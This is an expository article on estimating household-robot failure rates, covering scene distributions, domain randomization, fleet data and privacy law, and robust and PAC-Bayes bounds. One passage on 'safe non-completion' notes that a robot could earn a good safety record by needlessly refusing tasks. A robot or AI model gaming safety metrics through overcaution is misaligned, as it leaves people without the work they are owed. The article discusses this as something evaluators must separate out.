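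He and colleagues state that their pool of candidates need not match the distribution in deployment. Bumps 10 centimeters high are much rarer than flat ground on a living-room floor, so 1.47 in 10,000 is not the chance of a fall in a home. The real chance could well be lower, but it could also be higher because homes have stairs, cables and dogs, which the pool lacks.

### Ranges made for training

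Many robot tests use uniform distributions because their designers borrowed them from domain randomization, a training method. The developer varies settings such as friction, mass and lighting while a policy trains in simulation. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the most common version, which draws every setting uniformly between two limits. The developer hopes the policy will then handle the real world as one more variation.

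This works without any knowledge of frequencies. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) writes the underlying assumption as

P_DR(φ_real) > 0,

where P_DR is the randomization distribution and φ_real stands for the settings of the real world. Reality has to lie somewhere inside the ranges, and it doesn't matter how much probability it gets there. Developers therefore have good reason to choose wide ranges. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a user who finds friction hard to measure and so trains with a wide range of values.

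In *TRANSIC* (2024), for instance, training multiplies each object's mass by a factor drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5, so a mug at half its normal weight is as common as one at its normal weight. This may well teach the policy to grip carefully, but the weights of mugs in a real cupboard aren't distributed this way. The best ranges for training may not be realistic at all. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) shows that a developer can tune the ranges for how well the trained policy performs on the real task, whereas earlier work had set them by hand.

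When the same kind of range is used for testing, the result can be mistaken for a success rate in ordinary use. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, randomizes lighting, table textures, object placement, camera positions and more to make its evaluation "diverse, robust, and unbiased". Randomization stops a policy from succeeding by memorizing one layout, but a success rate can only be unbiased with respect to some distribution, in this case the one the designers chose. They also chose it separately for each type of task. The manipulation tasks vary only in appearance, while the tasks that test generalization vary in all three groups of settings.

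The published ranges may not match the ones in use. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calls domain randomization the least disciplined part of how researchers train robot hands. It describes one project whose released code has a joint-noise range four times as wide as its paper states, and another whose code sets the disturbance force described in its paper to zero.

### One controller, four success rates

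*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) shows how much the choice of scenes matters. Kim used a scripted controller to make a simulated Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Kim kept the controller the same and varied eight settings, including friction from 0.05 to 1.2, mass from 0.05 to 2 kilograms, the object's size and shape, and the number of obstacles.

| Scenes | Runs | Success rate |
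|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all ranges | 10,000 | 33.3% |
| Focused on the boundary between success and failure | 10,000 | 63.9% |
| Both sets pooled | 20,000 | 48.6% |
| Suite of 68 industrial scenarios | 68 | 100% |

For the second set, Kim divided the range of each continuous setting into ten bins and kept the bins where the controller had succeeded 30 to 70% of the time, to show where success turns into failure. The success rate almost doubled, although Kim deliberately set aside 30% of these runs for slippery objects (friction below 0.3) weighing at least half a kilogram.

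The pooled success rate of 48.6% depends on the number of runs in each set. It would have been 56% with 30,000 boundary-focused runs instead of 10,000, if the success rate within each set stayed the same. Kim uses the pooled runs to fit a model of risk, and having nearly equal numbers of successes and failures helps with that. But the pooled figure is a meaningful success rate only if half of all objects come from each set. Because Kim knows how both sets were drawn, importance weights could adjust the pooled runs to match the even spread.

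*ROBOGATE* is a tool for deciding whether a robot is ready to deploy. One of its conditions is a success rate of at least 92%, which the controller easily meets in the 68 scenarios but misses by almost 60 percentage points in the evenly spread scenes.

The effect of a single range can be calculated from a formula that Kim fitted to the pooled runs. With friction μ and mass m in kilograms, the chance of success is

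1 / (1 + exp(1.469 − 3.691μ + 0.419m + 1.400μm)).

For an object of 0.3 kilograms, averaging this chance over different friction ranges gives the following success rates.

| Friction range | Spread evenly | Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.2 | 78% | 76% |
| 0.3 to 1.2 | 68% | 61% |
| 0.05 to 1.2 | 59% | 40% |

Lowering the bottom of the friction range from 0.6 to 0.05 reduces the controller's result by 19 points in one column and 36 in the other. The columns differ because a logarithmic scale, which Kim used for friction and mass, gives values from 0.05 to 0.1 the same total probability as values from 0.5 to 1. It puts 56% of objects below a friction of 0.3, compared with 22% for an even spread. "Uniform from 0.05 to 1.2" could describe either distribution, so the tester also needs to name the scale.

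Mass has a similar effect. At a friction of 0.6, with mass on a logarithmic scale, raising the upper mass limit from 0.5 to 2 kilograms lowers the success rate from 62% to 52%, even though the controller handles each object as well as before.

None of these rates is more correct than the others. A developer can narrow the ranges to make a robot look good or widen them to find faults. A flat distribution can overstate the failure rate by including many very slippery objects, and understate it by leaving out wet hands, moving people or anything else without a range, so it isn't cautious in general.

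### Wording the result

A result under a declared distribution should name the distribution in the same sentence as the rate. For the invented robot from the glass example, it could read:

> In 100,000 simulated rollouts, version 3 of the policy failed 20 times, or 2.0 times in 10,000 (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). The testers drew the scenes independently from version 2 of their kitchen distribution, which puts a glass near a table edge in 1% of scenes. They chose this share and did not measure it in homes.

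The tester should publish the statement with the code for the distribution, the definition of failure, the random seeds, and, if they used importance sampling, the weights. Shortening the statement to "The robot fails twice in 10,000 tasks" omits the conditions under which the original statement is true.

The statement of the test distribution should also name the simulator. Kim trained a version of GR00T N1.6, a robot policy from Nvidia, that succeeded in 97.65% of tasks in LIBERO-Spatial, a widely used set of tabletop tasks. The same policy succeeded in none of *ROBOGATE*'s 68 scenarios, which run in a different simulator with different objects and cameras.

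Readers also need to know whether the developer trained the policy on scenes from D, since a public distribution is easy to train for. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on tasks from the LIBERO collection, where the original test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. The policies' success rates ranged from 63.8 to 98.5% on the unchanged tasks. After changes to features such as object positions, camera views or instructions, the averages ranged from 33.9 to 71.2%. Some policies went through the usual grasping motion even when the object was gone. Testing on fresh scenes from the same program would not reveal this memorization if the program always puts the soup can in roughly the same place.

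The most useful addition is a failure rate for each kind of scene. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for groups of cooperating language models: it estimates failures separately for each category of request, then combines them using either a usage log or a declared profile. For the glass robot, the two rates are 2% with a glass near the edge and one in a million without. A family that leaves a glass there 5% of the time can put in its own figure and get

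0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or one failure in 1,000 tasks, five times the published rate. This assumes that the family's glasses resemble those in the test. If the test glasses were all empty tumblers and the family drinks wine, the 2% may be wrong for them as well.

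## Collecting the distribution from robots already in homes

To put its own figure into such a calculation, a family must know how often it leaves a glass near the edge of the table, and few families keep count. A robot that already clears the table could count for them. If enough homes had such robots, a tester could take P from their service records instead of from other people's videos, a generator or a declared distribution.

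There are strong reasons to wait until those records exist. They would contain the scenes the robot encounters at the hours when its owners use it, in the right proportions for those owners. They would also show what people ask a robot to do and how they move around it while it works, which videos of paid contributors doing their own chores can't show. Because the pictures would come from the robot's own cameras, the tester could see the same images the policy received.

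Common conditions would take almost no time to measure. Suppose 10,000 robots in 10,000 homes each check one dinner table this evening. If 1% of the tables have a glass near the edge, these checks estimate that share to within 10%, compared with 45% for the 10,000 visits to 100 homes in the earlier example. The tester can then combine the share with failure rates from simulation to estimate the probability of failure without waiting for a real glass to break. After a software update, the tester has to rerun the simulations but can reuse the measured share, since it stays roughly the same.

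### Household fleets in late 2026

The only indoor robots at work in millions of homes are vacuum cleaners. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, has sold tens of millions of them. Many current models carry cameras and map the floor, so researchers could use their logs to estimate how often cables, shoes and toys lie in the way. But the logs would lack views of tabletops, which the robots see only from below, and examples of robots handing objects to people.

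Very few homes have robots that could clear the table. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025. He estimates that only the low thousands are doing work, across all settings, and thinks people bought most of the rest for entertainment.

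The best-known household model is NEO, a 30-kilogram, soft-bodied humanoid made by 1X, which took 10,000 preorders in five days in October 2025. In April 2026, the robots leaving the production line were going first to 1X's own team, partly for testing in homes (1X, *NEO Factory*, 2026). 1X aimed to make the first private deliveries by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports that 1X was still taking preorders in early October 2026 and warns against reading company plans as evidence of widespread use.

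Figure, a Californian competitor, tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes in September. They completed 237 of 420 attempts to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, according to 爱范儿's Chinese report *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The test took place in real houses but used a declared distribution. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented the homes. Each trial began with the test objects already in position, including 13 to 15 toys for the tidying task, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* (2026).

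Figure also has a partnership with the property company Brookfield to build a training dataset. Figure's *Project Go-Big* gives 100,000 as the number of residential units Brookfield owns, though Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* describes the partnership as access to video from 100,000 homes. Sunday Robotics has scanned rooms in more than 500 homes and collected over 10,000 hours of navigation data, its research director told WFTV. Both companies are collecting this data for training, so it doesn't record what customers' robots encounter in service. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of its Optimus robot to late 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

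NEO could record far more than a vacuum cleaner. It has microphones that locate sounds and two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras that can take 90 pictures a second. Its owners can book a remote "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it hasn't learned (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers must agree to let employees in virtual-reality headsets control the robot and look around the home through its cameras.

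The owner decides when an operator may connect, can have people blurred in the picture, and can mark rooms as no-go zones, according to The Jerusalem Post. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the robot's ears light up blue during a session and that the owner can end it. The company collects this data to improve its product. Neither of its two announcements mentions giving scene counts to outside testers.

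### How many hours a safety claim needs

A fleet could also count harmful events directly, as Waymo does with crashes, but this takes much longer than counting glasses. Suppose harmful events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then exp(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives the same 3/n as for combinations that never appear in video:

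exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

A company therefore needs 3 million hours without a harmful event to claim fewer than one per million hours. The table shows how long that takes if each robot works two hours a day.

| Robots | Hours per day | Time to reach 3 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 137 years |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 4.1 years |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 150 days |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 15 days |

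The third row matches NEO's preorders, and 1X hopes to be building 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. But companies deliver robots gradually. If a company delivers 10,000 evenly over a year, they accumulate 3 million hours after about eleven months. If one harmful event occurs before then, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The company also has to hear about every event. If owners report only half of them, 3 million hours without a report supports a claim of at most two events per million hours. Owners are least likely to report small harms, and the robot may miss them too, for example if it leaves the room before a badly placed glass falls.

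Current experience is far below these totals. Salvador reports that Figure's robots operated for about 1,250 hours in a ten-month trial at a BMW plant. Even if nobody was harmed in that time, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be one event per 417 hours, and that was with extra safety barriers the plant had put up.

A target of one event per million hours is too lenient for serious harms such as scalding a child. Ten thousand robots working two hours a day accumulate 7.3 million hours a year, so the target would allow about seven such injuries annually, although the same rate would be excellent for broken glasses.

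Injury risk depends mostly on the hours when somebody is within the robot's reach, which safety engineers call exposure. NEO's owners can schedule chores for when they are out. If people are within reach for a tenth of the working time, 3 million fleet hours include only 300,000 hours of exposure. The upper bound on injuries is then one per 100,000 hours near people.

### Who buys first, and how they adapt

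The first homes in a service record will be unusual. Most now seem to belong to employees of robot companies, who know how the machines fail and can tidy accordingly. The next will belong to customers, mainly in the United States, who can pay $20,000 or $499 a month and accept the cameras. In an informal reader poll for TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 340 people called the robot a total breach of privacy, and 48 were happy to let it train in their home. Weighting can correct for country or household size, as it can with video, but it can't correct for the absence of homes that refused the cameras, because the fleet has no data from them.

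Owners also prepare their homes. They may clear the floor, put the crystal on a high shelf and close the nursery to the robot. The prepared scenes belong in these owners' P because their robots work in them, so including them doesn't bias the result for these owners. The result is wrong when the manufacturer applies it to customers who don't prepare their homes, or when the first owners stop preparing theirs after a few months.

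People will also stop asking the robot to do tasks that went badly. Suppose a robot breaks 2% of the wine glasses it handles and 0.01% of everything else, and wine glasses are 10% of the items it handles. It breaks about 21 items in 10,000. After a few accidents, the owners wash most wine glasses themselves, and wine glasses drop to 1% of the items the robot handles. It now breaks about 3 items in 10,000, so its breakage rate has fallen sevenfold even though its policy hasn't changed. If the company announces the lower rate and owners start trusting the robot with wine glasses again, the rate goes back up.

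Keeping a separate failure rate for each kind of scene partly corrects for this. The 2% rate for wine glasses stays visible, though fewer new cases arrive to update it.

### Remote operators and software updates

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that remote operators will do most of the work at first. In an early demonstration, a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with NEO, which put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water. The Russian report *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) says that a company operator in a headset controlled all of it. A log of that day is good evidence about the scenes in the house, because the table looks the same whoever controls the arm, but it contains almost no evidence about how often the policy fails.

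Outcomes are harder to interpret when the policy works alone but a person takes over just before something goes wrong. Suppose the policy would fail in 50 of 10,000 tasks, and operators prevent 45 of those failures. The log then contains only 5. Figure avoided this undercount in its 30 homes by counting any human safety intervention as a failure. In ordinary service, that rule can count too many failures, because cautious operators also step in when the policy would not have failed. If operators take over 200 times in all, the total is 205 failures instead of 50.

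The true figure is between 5 and 205. A developer could narrow the range by simulating what the policy would have done next without each takeover, as Waymo simulates how its near misses could have gone. The simulated kitchen would have to be accurate enough to show whether the glass would have fallen.

Software updates limit how much evidence any one policy can collect. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every update, and AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, a company press release, describes a model that improves with data the robot collects itself. If 10,000 robots receive a new policy every 30 days, they run each version for a combined 600,000 hours. If no harmful events occur in that time, the evidence supports a claim that the rate is below five per million hours. Supporting a claim of one per million before the next update would take 50,000 robots.

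A company can add up the hours of several versions if it has good reason to think the new one is no worse. That evidence usually comes from simulation and laboratory trials, so the claim no longer rests on service data alone. Updates can also change the scenes. Once a robot can carry hot pans, people will ask it to, which adds hot pans to P.

For now, a fleet's scene counts are more useful than its failure counts, because they stay valid longer and operators don't distort them. But collecting them requires someone to keep track of what is in people's homes.

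### The Roomba images and the law

Pictures that household robots took of people in their homes have already leaked. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published an investigation into images taken in 2020 by development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, which hires workers to label training data, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted them in private online groups.

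iRobot answered that these were modified robots that it never sold to the public. They had gone to employees and paid collectors who had signed agreements and whose machines carried a sticker warning that they were recording. It was up to those people to remove anything sensitive from the robot's surroundings, including children. Following that instruction would have kept children out of the record, as the filters on household video do, but the leak shows that not everybody followed it.

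iRobot ended its work with Scale AI after the leak, and has since gone bankrupt. The wider risk remains. Fortune (2025) describes NEO as a walking robot with a camera in the house, and a later headline on the same page concerns a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. Since the Roomba tests, remote viewing has also moved from paid collectors to customers. A NEO buyer has more control over it than the Roomba testers' families seem to have had, through time windows, blurring and a visible light. These controls limit what operators see and can also thin out the record. A blurred figure still shows a tester that a person was standing by the sink, but not whether they had noticed the robot.

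Visitors keep some legal protection even when the owner has signed the terms of sale. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation exempts people who film at home for purely personal purposes, but not a manufacturer that receives the footage. The manufacturer needs a legal basis for using images of anyone who appears in it, including a plumber who has never seen the terms. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also gives users of connected products the right to obtain the data those products generate and share it with others. A household might therefore give its robot's readings to an outside tester. The right is much weaker for information that the company's software derives from those readings, which may include the count of glasses. A visitor's personal data also still needs its own legal basis.

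US recording laws vary by state and are often strictest about sound. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents. California and several other states require everyone's consent when the conversation is confidential. Even under the federal rule, an owner's consent may not cover a conversation between two guests while the owner is out.

### Counting on the robot

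A fleet could avoid sending most of these pictures. NEO already runs its vision software on its onboard computer, so it could check each scene against a list of conditions, such as "glass within 2 centimeters of an edge" or "toddler within reach", and send only the counts, without any images going to a labeling company. The counts can also include scenes with children.

But the tester has to write the list in advance and can't go back to the pictures when a robot fails in a way that nobody listed. The software's mistakes also matter more for rare conditions. Suppose a toddler comes within reach in 20 of 10,000 homes. If the software notices 18 of them and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 other homes, it will count about 28 homes. A tester who has measured both error rates can correct the average but can't tell which homes were false alarms.

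Counts can still give people away. If a company publishes a total on Monday, one household joins, and the total rises by one on Tuesday, anyone who knows who joined has learned something about that home. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this by adding random noise before publication. Let M be the publishing procedure, and D and D′ two sets of records that differ in one home. The procedure satisfies the definition if, for every set A of possible results,

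Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A].

The privacy parameter ε limits how much one home's participation can change the probability of any published result. At ε = 0.1, participation can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, which is about 1.105, an increase of about 10.5%.

Each home can change a count of homes by at most one, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε to the count meets the definition. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 homes at ε = 0.1, whether the condition is common or rare.

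| Homes with the condition, out of 10,000 | Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the count |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 2 | 707% |

The noise therefore hides rare conditions first. A larger fleet helps, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of homes. If the condition in the third row is equally common among a million homes, it occurs in 2,000 of them, and the noise is 0.7% of the count. A company could also choose ε = 1, which cuts the noise to 1.4 homes but lets one household's presence make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

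Publishing counts for a long list of conditions quickly weakens the privacy protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε for all published counts add up. If 100 counts have to share a total of 0.1, each gets 0.001, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of about 1,400 homes. Better methods reduce the noise, but a tester still can't request a count for every pair of objects in a kitchen. Repeating the counts every month uses up the same total.

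All this assumes that households trust the company with their exact answers. If they don't, each robot can randomize its answer before sending it, reporting the truth only slightly more often than the opposite. At ε = 0.1, the estimated total for 10,000 homes has a standard deviation of about 1,000, enough to obscure even a condition found in one home in ten. With a trusted company, the standard deviation is 14, and 95% of published counts fall within 30 of the truth. Even then, an outside tester who receives a count of 20 can't rule out a true count of 0 or 50.

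## Worst-case and distributionally robust bounds

A tester who receives such a count can use a range of values for it instead of a single one. Suppose 10,000 robots checked one table each, and the true number of tables with a glass near the edge is between 0 and 50, or at most 0.5%. With the failure rates from the glass example, the robot fails between once in a million tasks and about once in 10,000, and the tester can report the higher failure rate.

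The same reasoning applies to the whole of P, because household video, generators and service records each give a distribution that is wrong somewhere. A claim that holds for every distribution in a collection is true as long as the real one is in it. The claim also stays true when people change how they live, if the collection is wide enough to include those changes. The two possible mistakes also aren't equally bad, because a company may injure a child if it expects too few toddlers, but wastes some engineering if it expects too many.

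Testers can avoid committing to a single scene distribution P in three ways. They can give a guarantee that holds for every scene in a stated set, calculate the largest failure probability over a collection of distributions, or publish failure rates by scene type and let users supply the weights.

### Guarantees for every scene in a set

Let C be a set of scenes in which the robot's chance of failure is never above c. Then p ≤ c for every base distribution that produces only scenes from C. If a share η of real scenes falls outside C, the robot might fail in all of those, so

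p ≤ (1 − η)c + η.

In the glass example c is 2%, so the robot fails in at most 2% of tasks, whatever share of tables has a glass near the edge. This bound holds for every household the example covers, but it is about a hundred times the estimate of 2.01 in 10,000.

Rollouts alone can't prove such a guarantee, because some scenes always go untested. Kim's conditions for deployment include zero collisions in testing. Even if the 68 industrial scenarios were random draws, completing all of them without a collision would still be consistent with a collision rate of up to 4.3%.

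A proof has to come from a model of how the robot moves. Reachability analysis computes the states from which the robot can still avoid a given failure, and control barrier functions restrict its motion to keep it within safe limits. A developer could use these methods to keep an arm slow near people in every kitchen, without any statistics about kitchens. But the proof covers only what the model contains. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller allowed for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by 5.3 degrees.

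If C includes every scene that could ever occur, c is 1 and the guarantee is empty, because some failure is always possible. For example, somebody can bump the arm while it lifts a glass.

### Protection when the task fails

Tsai and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to guarantee that the robot does no harm instead of guaranteeing that it completes its task. Household robots will meet objects and requests they weren't trained for, so no developer can promise that they will complete every task. But a robot that can't deliver a hot drink may still be able to put it down away from people. The researchers call for "open-world safety", meaning that stated protections against physical harm should hold in unfamiliar situations, even when the task fails. They count an unfinished task that ends without harm as "safe non-completion".

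The main example is a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table edge. Moving the lamp would drag the pitcher off the table, even if the robot has handled many lamps and pitchers and its arm never touches this pitcher. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle, ask, or leave the lamp where it is.

The protection must be both valid and viable. It is valid if the robot's current constraints still express the safety requirement. For example, a robot interrupted while rinsing paint out of a dark cloth must not treat the cloth as clean an hour later just because a task record lists it as clean. The protection is viable if the robot still has a safe way to respond. If a person steps in front of a robot carrying a full container of water, a hard stop may throw the water at them, while a gentler stop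 works only if it starts earlier.

This position paper has no experiments of its own, and the evidence it cites is mixed. In 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out safety rules from camera images for a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place. The robot reliably enforced correct boundaries. That supports the paper's emphasis on understanding the scene, but a robot is also most likely to misread a scene when it is unfamiliar.

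Tsai and colleagues promise safety only if a faulty planner can't bypass the safety mechanism and the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely. The second condition may not hold in every home, and how often it does again depends on P.

Still, a protection of this kind can make P matter less. Suppose the glass robot looks for glasses near the edge before it starts, and leaves the table alone if it sees one. If it notices 95% of them, its failure rate in glass scenes falls from 2% to 0.1%. The estimate for ordinary use falls to 1.1 in 100,000, and the guaranteed bound for any share of glass scenes falls to 1 in 1,000. However, the robot then leaves almost 1% of tables uncleared. Tsai and colleagues want evaluators to separate safe non-completion from needless refusal, so that a robot can't get a good safety record by doing nothing. The 95% is an average, and the rate may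 be lower for thin crystal in dim light.

### The largest failure probability over an ambiguity set

A guarantee for every scene ignores whatever the tester does know about frequencies. A distributionally robust bound uses that knowledge without treating it as exact. The tester starts from a best guess P and collects all the distributions P′ that are close enough to P to remain believable. This collection is the ambiguity set A, and the bound is

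p̄ = max Σ P′(x) f(x), over all P′ in A.

What "close enough" means depends on how the tester measures the difference between two distributions. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event. It gives the set

½ Σ |P′(x) − P(x)| ≤ r,

where r is the radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) connects this set to the statistician Peter Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction r of the data comes from an arbitrary source.

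For the glass robot, the bound at r = 0.01 depends on how much detail the description of a scene contains. If the description records only whether a glass is near the edge, the share of scenes with a glass near the edge can rise from 1% to 2%. The robot still fails in 2% of them, so the bound is roughly 2p. If the description is detailed enough to determine the outcome, including whether the gripper slips, the worst P′ moves 1% of the total probability from scenes where the robot succeeds to scenes where it fails. The bound is then p + 0.01, about fifty times p.

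The bound from the short description holds only if glasses in real homes are no harder to handle than the ones in the test. The bound from the full description doesn't need that assumption, and the difference between the two shows how much the assumption changes the bound.

Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions:

Σ P′(x) ln(P′(x)/P(x)) ≤ r.

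For fully described scenes, the bound p̄ is the value above p that solves

p̄ ln(p̄/p) + (1 − p̄) ln((1 − p̄)/(1 − p)) = r.

With r = 0.01 it is about 0.46%, or 23 times p.

The tester can also cap the density ratio, so that no scene is more than G times as common as P says:

P′(x) ≤ G × P(x).

Then p̄ is at most Gp. Its exact value is the average chance of failure over the worst 1/G of scenes. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) expresses this average as a conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance.

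| Ambiguity set | Bound if the description records only the glass | Bound if the description fixes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, r = 0.01 | 4.0 in 10,000 | 102 in 10,000 |
| Kullback–Leibler, r = 0.01 | 5.4 in 10,000 | 46 in 10,000 |
| Density ratio, G = 2 | 4.0 in 10,000 | 4.0 in 10,000 |

The cap is a strong assumption when the description is detailed, though it looks best because its bound shrinks in proportion to p. In the earlier example of toddlers and glasses, a tester who had both separate shares exactly right but assumed too little dependence could be wrong by a factor of ten about how often the two occur together.

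Scenes that P leaves out are a bigger problem. An earlier review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), explains that a total-variation set can add scenarios to which P gave zero probability, whereas a Kullback–Leibler set can't. A density-ratio cap can't either, since G times zero is zero. If a company has deleted every toddler from its video, scenes with toddlers will have zero probability under both the Kullback–Leibler set and the cap, however large the radius or G.

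Wasserstein distance allows new scenes, but charges for how far they are from the old ones. Picture P as a pile of sand that somebody reshapes into P′. If γ(x, x′) is the amount moved from scene x to scene x′, and d is the distance between them, the set is

min Σ γ(x, x′) d(x, x′) ≤ r,

where the minimum is over all ways of turning one pile into the other.

Suppose a glass stands within 2 centimeters of the edge on 1% of tables, and in each centimeter farther in on another 0.5% of tables. The share near the edge doubles if the closest glasses beyond 2 centimeters move outward by an average of 1 centimeter on 1% of tables, which is 0.01 centimeters averaged over all tables. A radius of 0.01 centimeters is therefore enough to double p, and a radius of 1 centimeter raises the share to 11% and p̄ to 22 in 10,000.

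Distance is harder to define for whole kitchens than for one glass. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) train a neural network to describe environments using features that affect the robot's performance. They then search nearby descriptions for difficult environments and train the policy on those. This worked better than domain randomization in grasping tests on a real arm, but it doesn't certify the policy.

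### Guarantees that researchers have computed for robots

The simplest published bound adds an allowance to an ordinary confidence limit. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, run a policy n times in simulation and count k failures. They find the largest failure probability that would produce k or fewer failures with probability at least δ. They then add the allowance α, the amount by which the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one.

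They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by making its starting positions more variable than those used to compute the bound. For values of α up to 0.15, the bound held with at least the stated confidence whenever the failure probability rose by no more than α. For the glass robot, 20 failures in 100,000 rollouts give a 95% upper limit of 0.029%, and an α of 0.01 raises it to 1.03%. The bound can't fall below α, however many rollouts the tester adds.

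PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") deal with a different gap, between the environments used for training and new ones from the same source. The designer first spreads probability over a family of policies. After seeing N training environments, the designer shifts this probability towards the policies that did well, and the robot draws its policy from the result. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final spread and the first one, and p̂ the failure rate in training. With confidence 1 − δ,

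p ≤ p̂ + √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

The square root is the penalty for fitting the policy to a limited set of environments. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) trains policies by minimizing this right-hand side and then reports a somewhat tighter version of the bound.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot among 20 to 40 cylinders | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
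| Same robot | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated arm grasping unfamiliar objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Small drone avoiding cylinders | 1,000, simulated | 88.6% | 18 of 20 real flights |
| Wheeled robot, allowing for a shift | 5,000 | 80.3% | 91.8% |

The guarantees in the first four rows hold with 99% confidence. The last row gives a distributionally robust bound. The robot trained mostly among thin cylinders and then drove among cylinders whose average radius was 11 centimeters larger. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819, and the guarantee covers every distribution within that divergence of the training distribution. The guarantee for the training distribution alone was 93.0%, so covering the other distributions lowered it by about 13 percentage points, although measured success was only about 3 points lower among the larger cylinders.

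The researchers knew the radius because they had defined both distributions, but nobody can calculate it for homes. With the same radius, the bound for the glass robot would be 2.2%, about 110 times p.

PAC-Bayes requires independent draws from P, but not a formula for it. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on how the data were produced. For example, a guarantee based on two thousand objects from a public library applies to that library, not to homes.

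Generated homes can help tighten such a claim. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses a generative model to choose the prior distribution over policies, then computes the bound from real environments. The bound holds for any prior the designer fixes in advance so, unlike in most other uses of generated homes, an unrealistic generator makes the result looser but not false.

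Bounding the probability of rare failures takes far more data. Even if a policy never failed and the designer did no fitting (K = 0), the tighter bound would require about 111,000 independent environments to show a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence.

### The choice of radius, and how loose the bounds get

A fair criticism of robust bounds is that they replace a guess about the distribution P with a guess about the radius r. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026), which designs controllers that can switch to a backup policy, assumes that the designer knows the radius. Vincent and colleagues concede that specifying α "may be challenging". *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the choice of plausible shifts the central question.

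We can estimate part of the radius from data. If 10,000 independent checks find a glass near the edge on 1% of tables, the true share is between about 0.8% and 1.2%, and p is between about 1.6 and 2.4 in 10,000. This range accounts for sampling error but not for bias in which homes were chosen.

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) presents a method in which the tester chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of a radius. The method then estimates the smallest change in the environment that would push failures above that rate. If one failure in 1,000 tasks is acceptable for the glass robot, the share of tables with a glass near the edge would have to rise from 1% to 5%. Readers can judge whether 5% is believable more easily than they can judge a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.04, which describes the same change.

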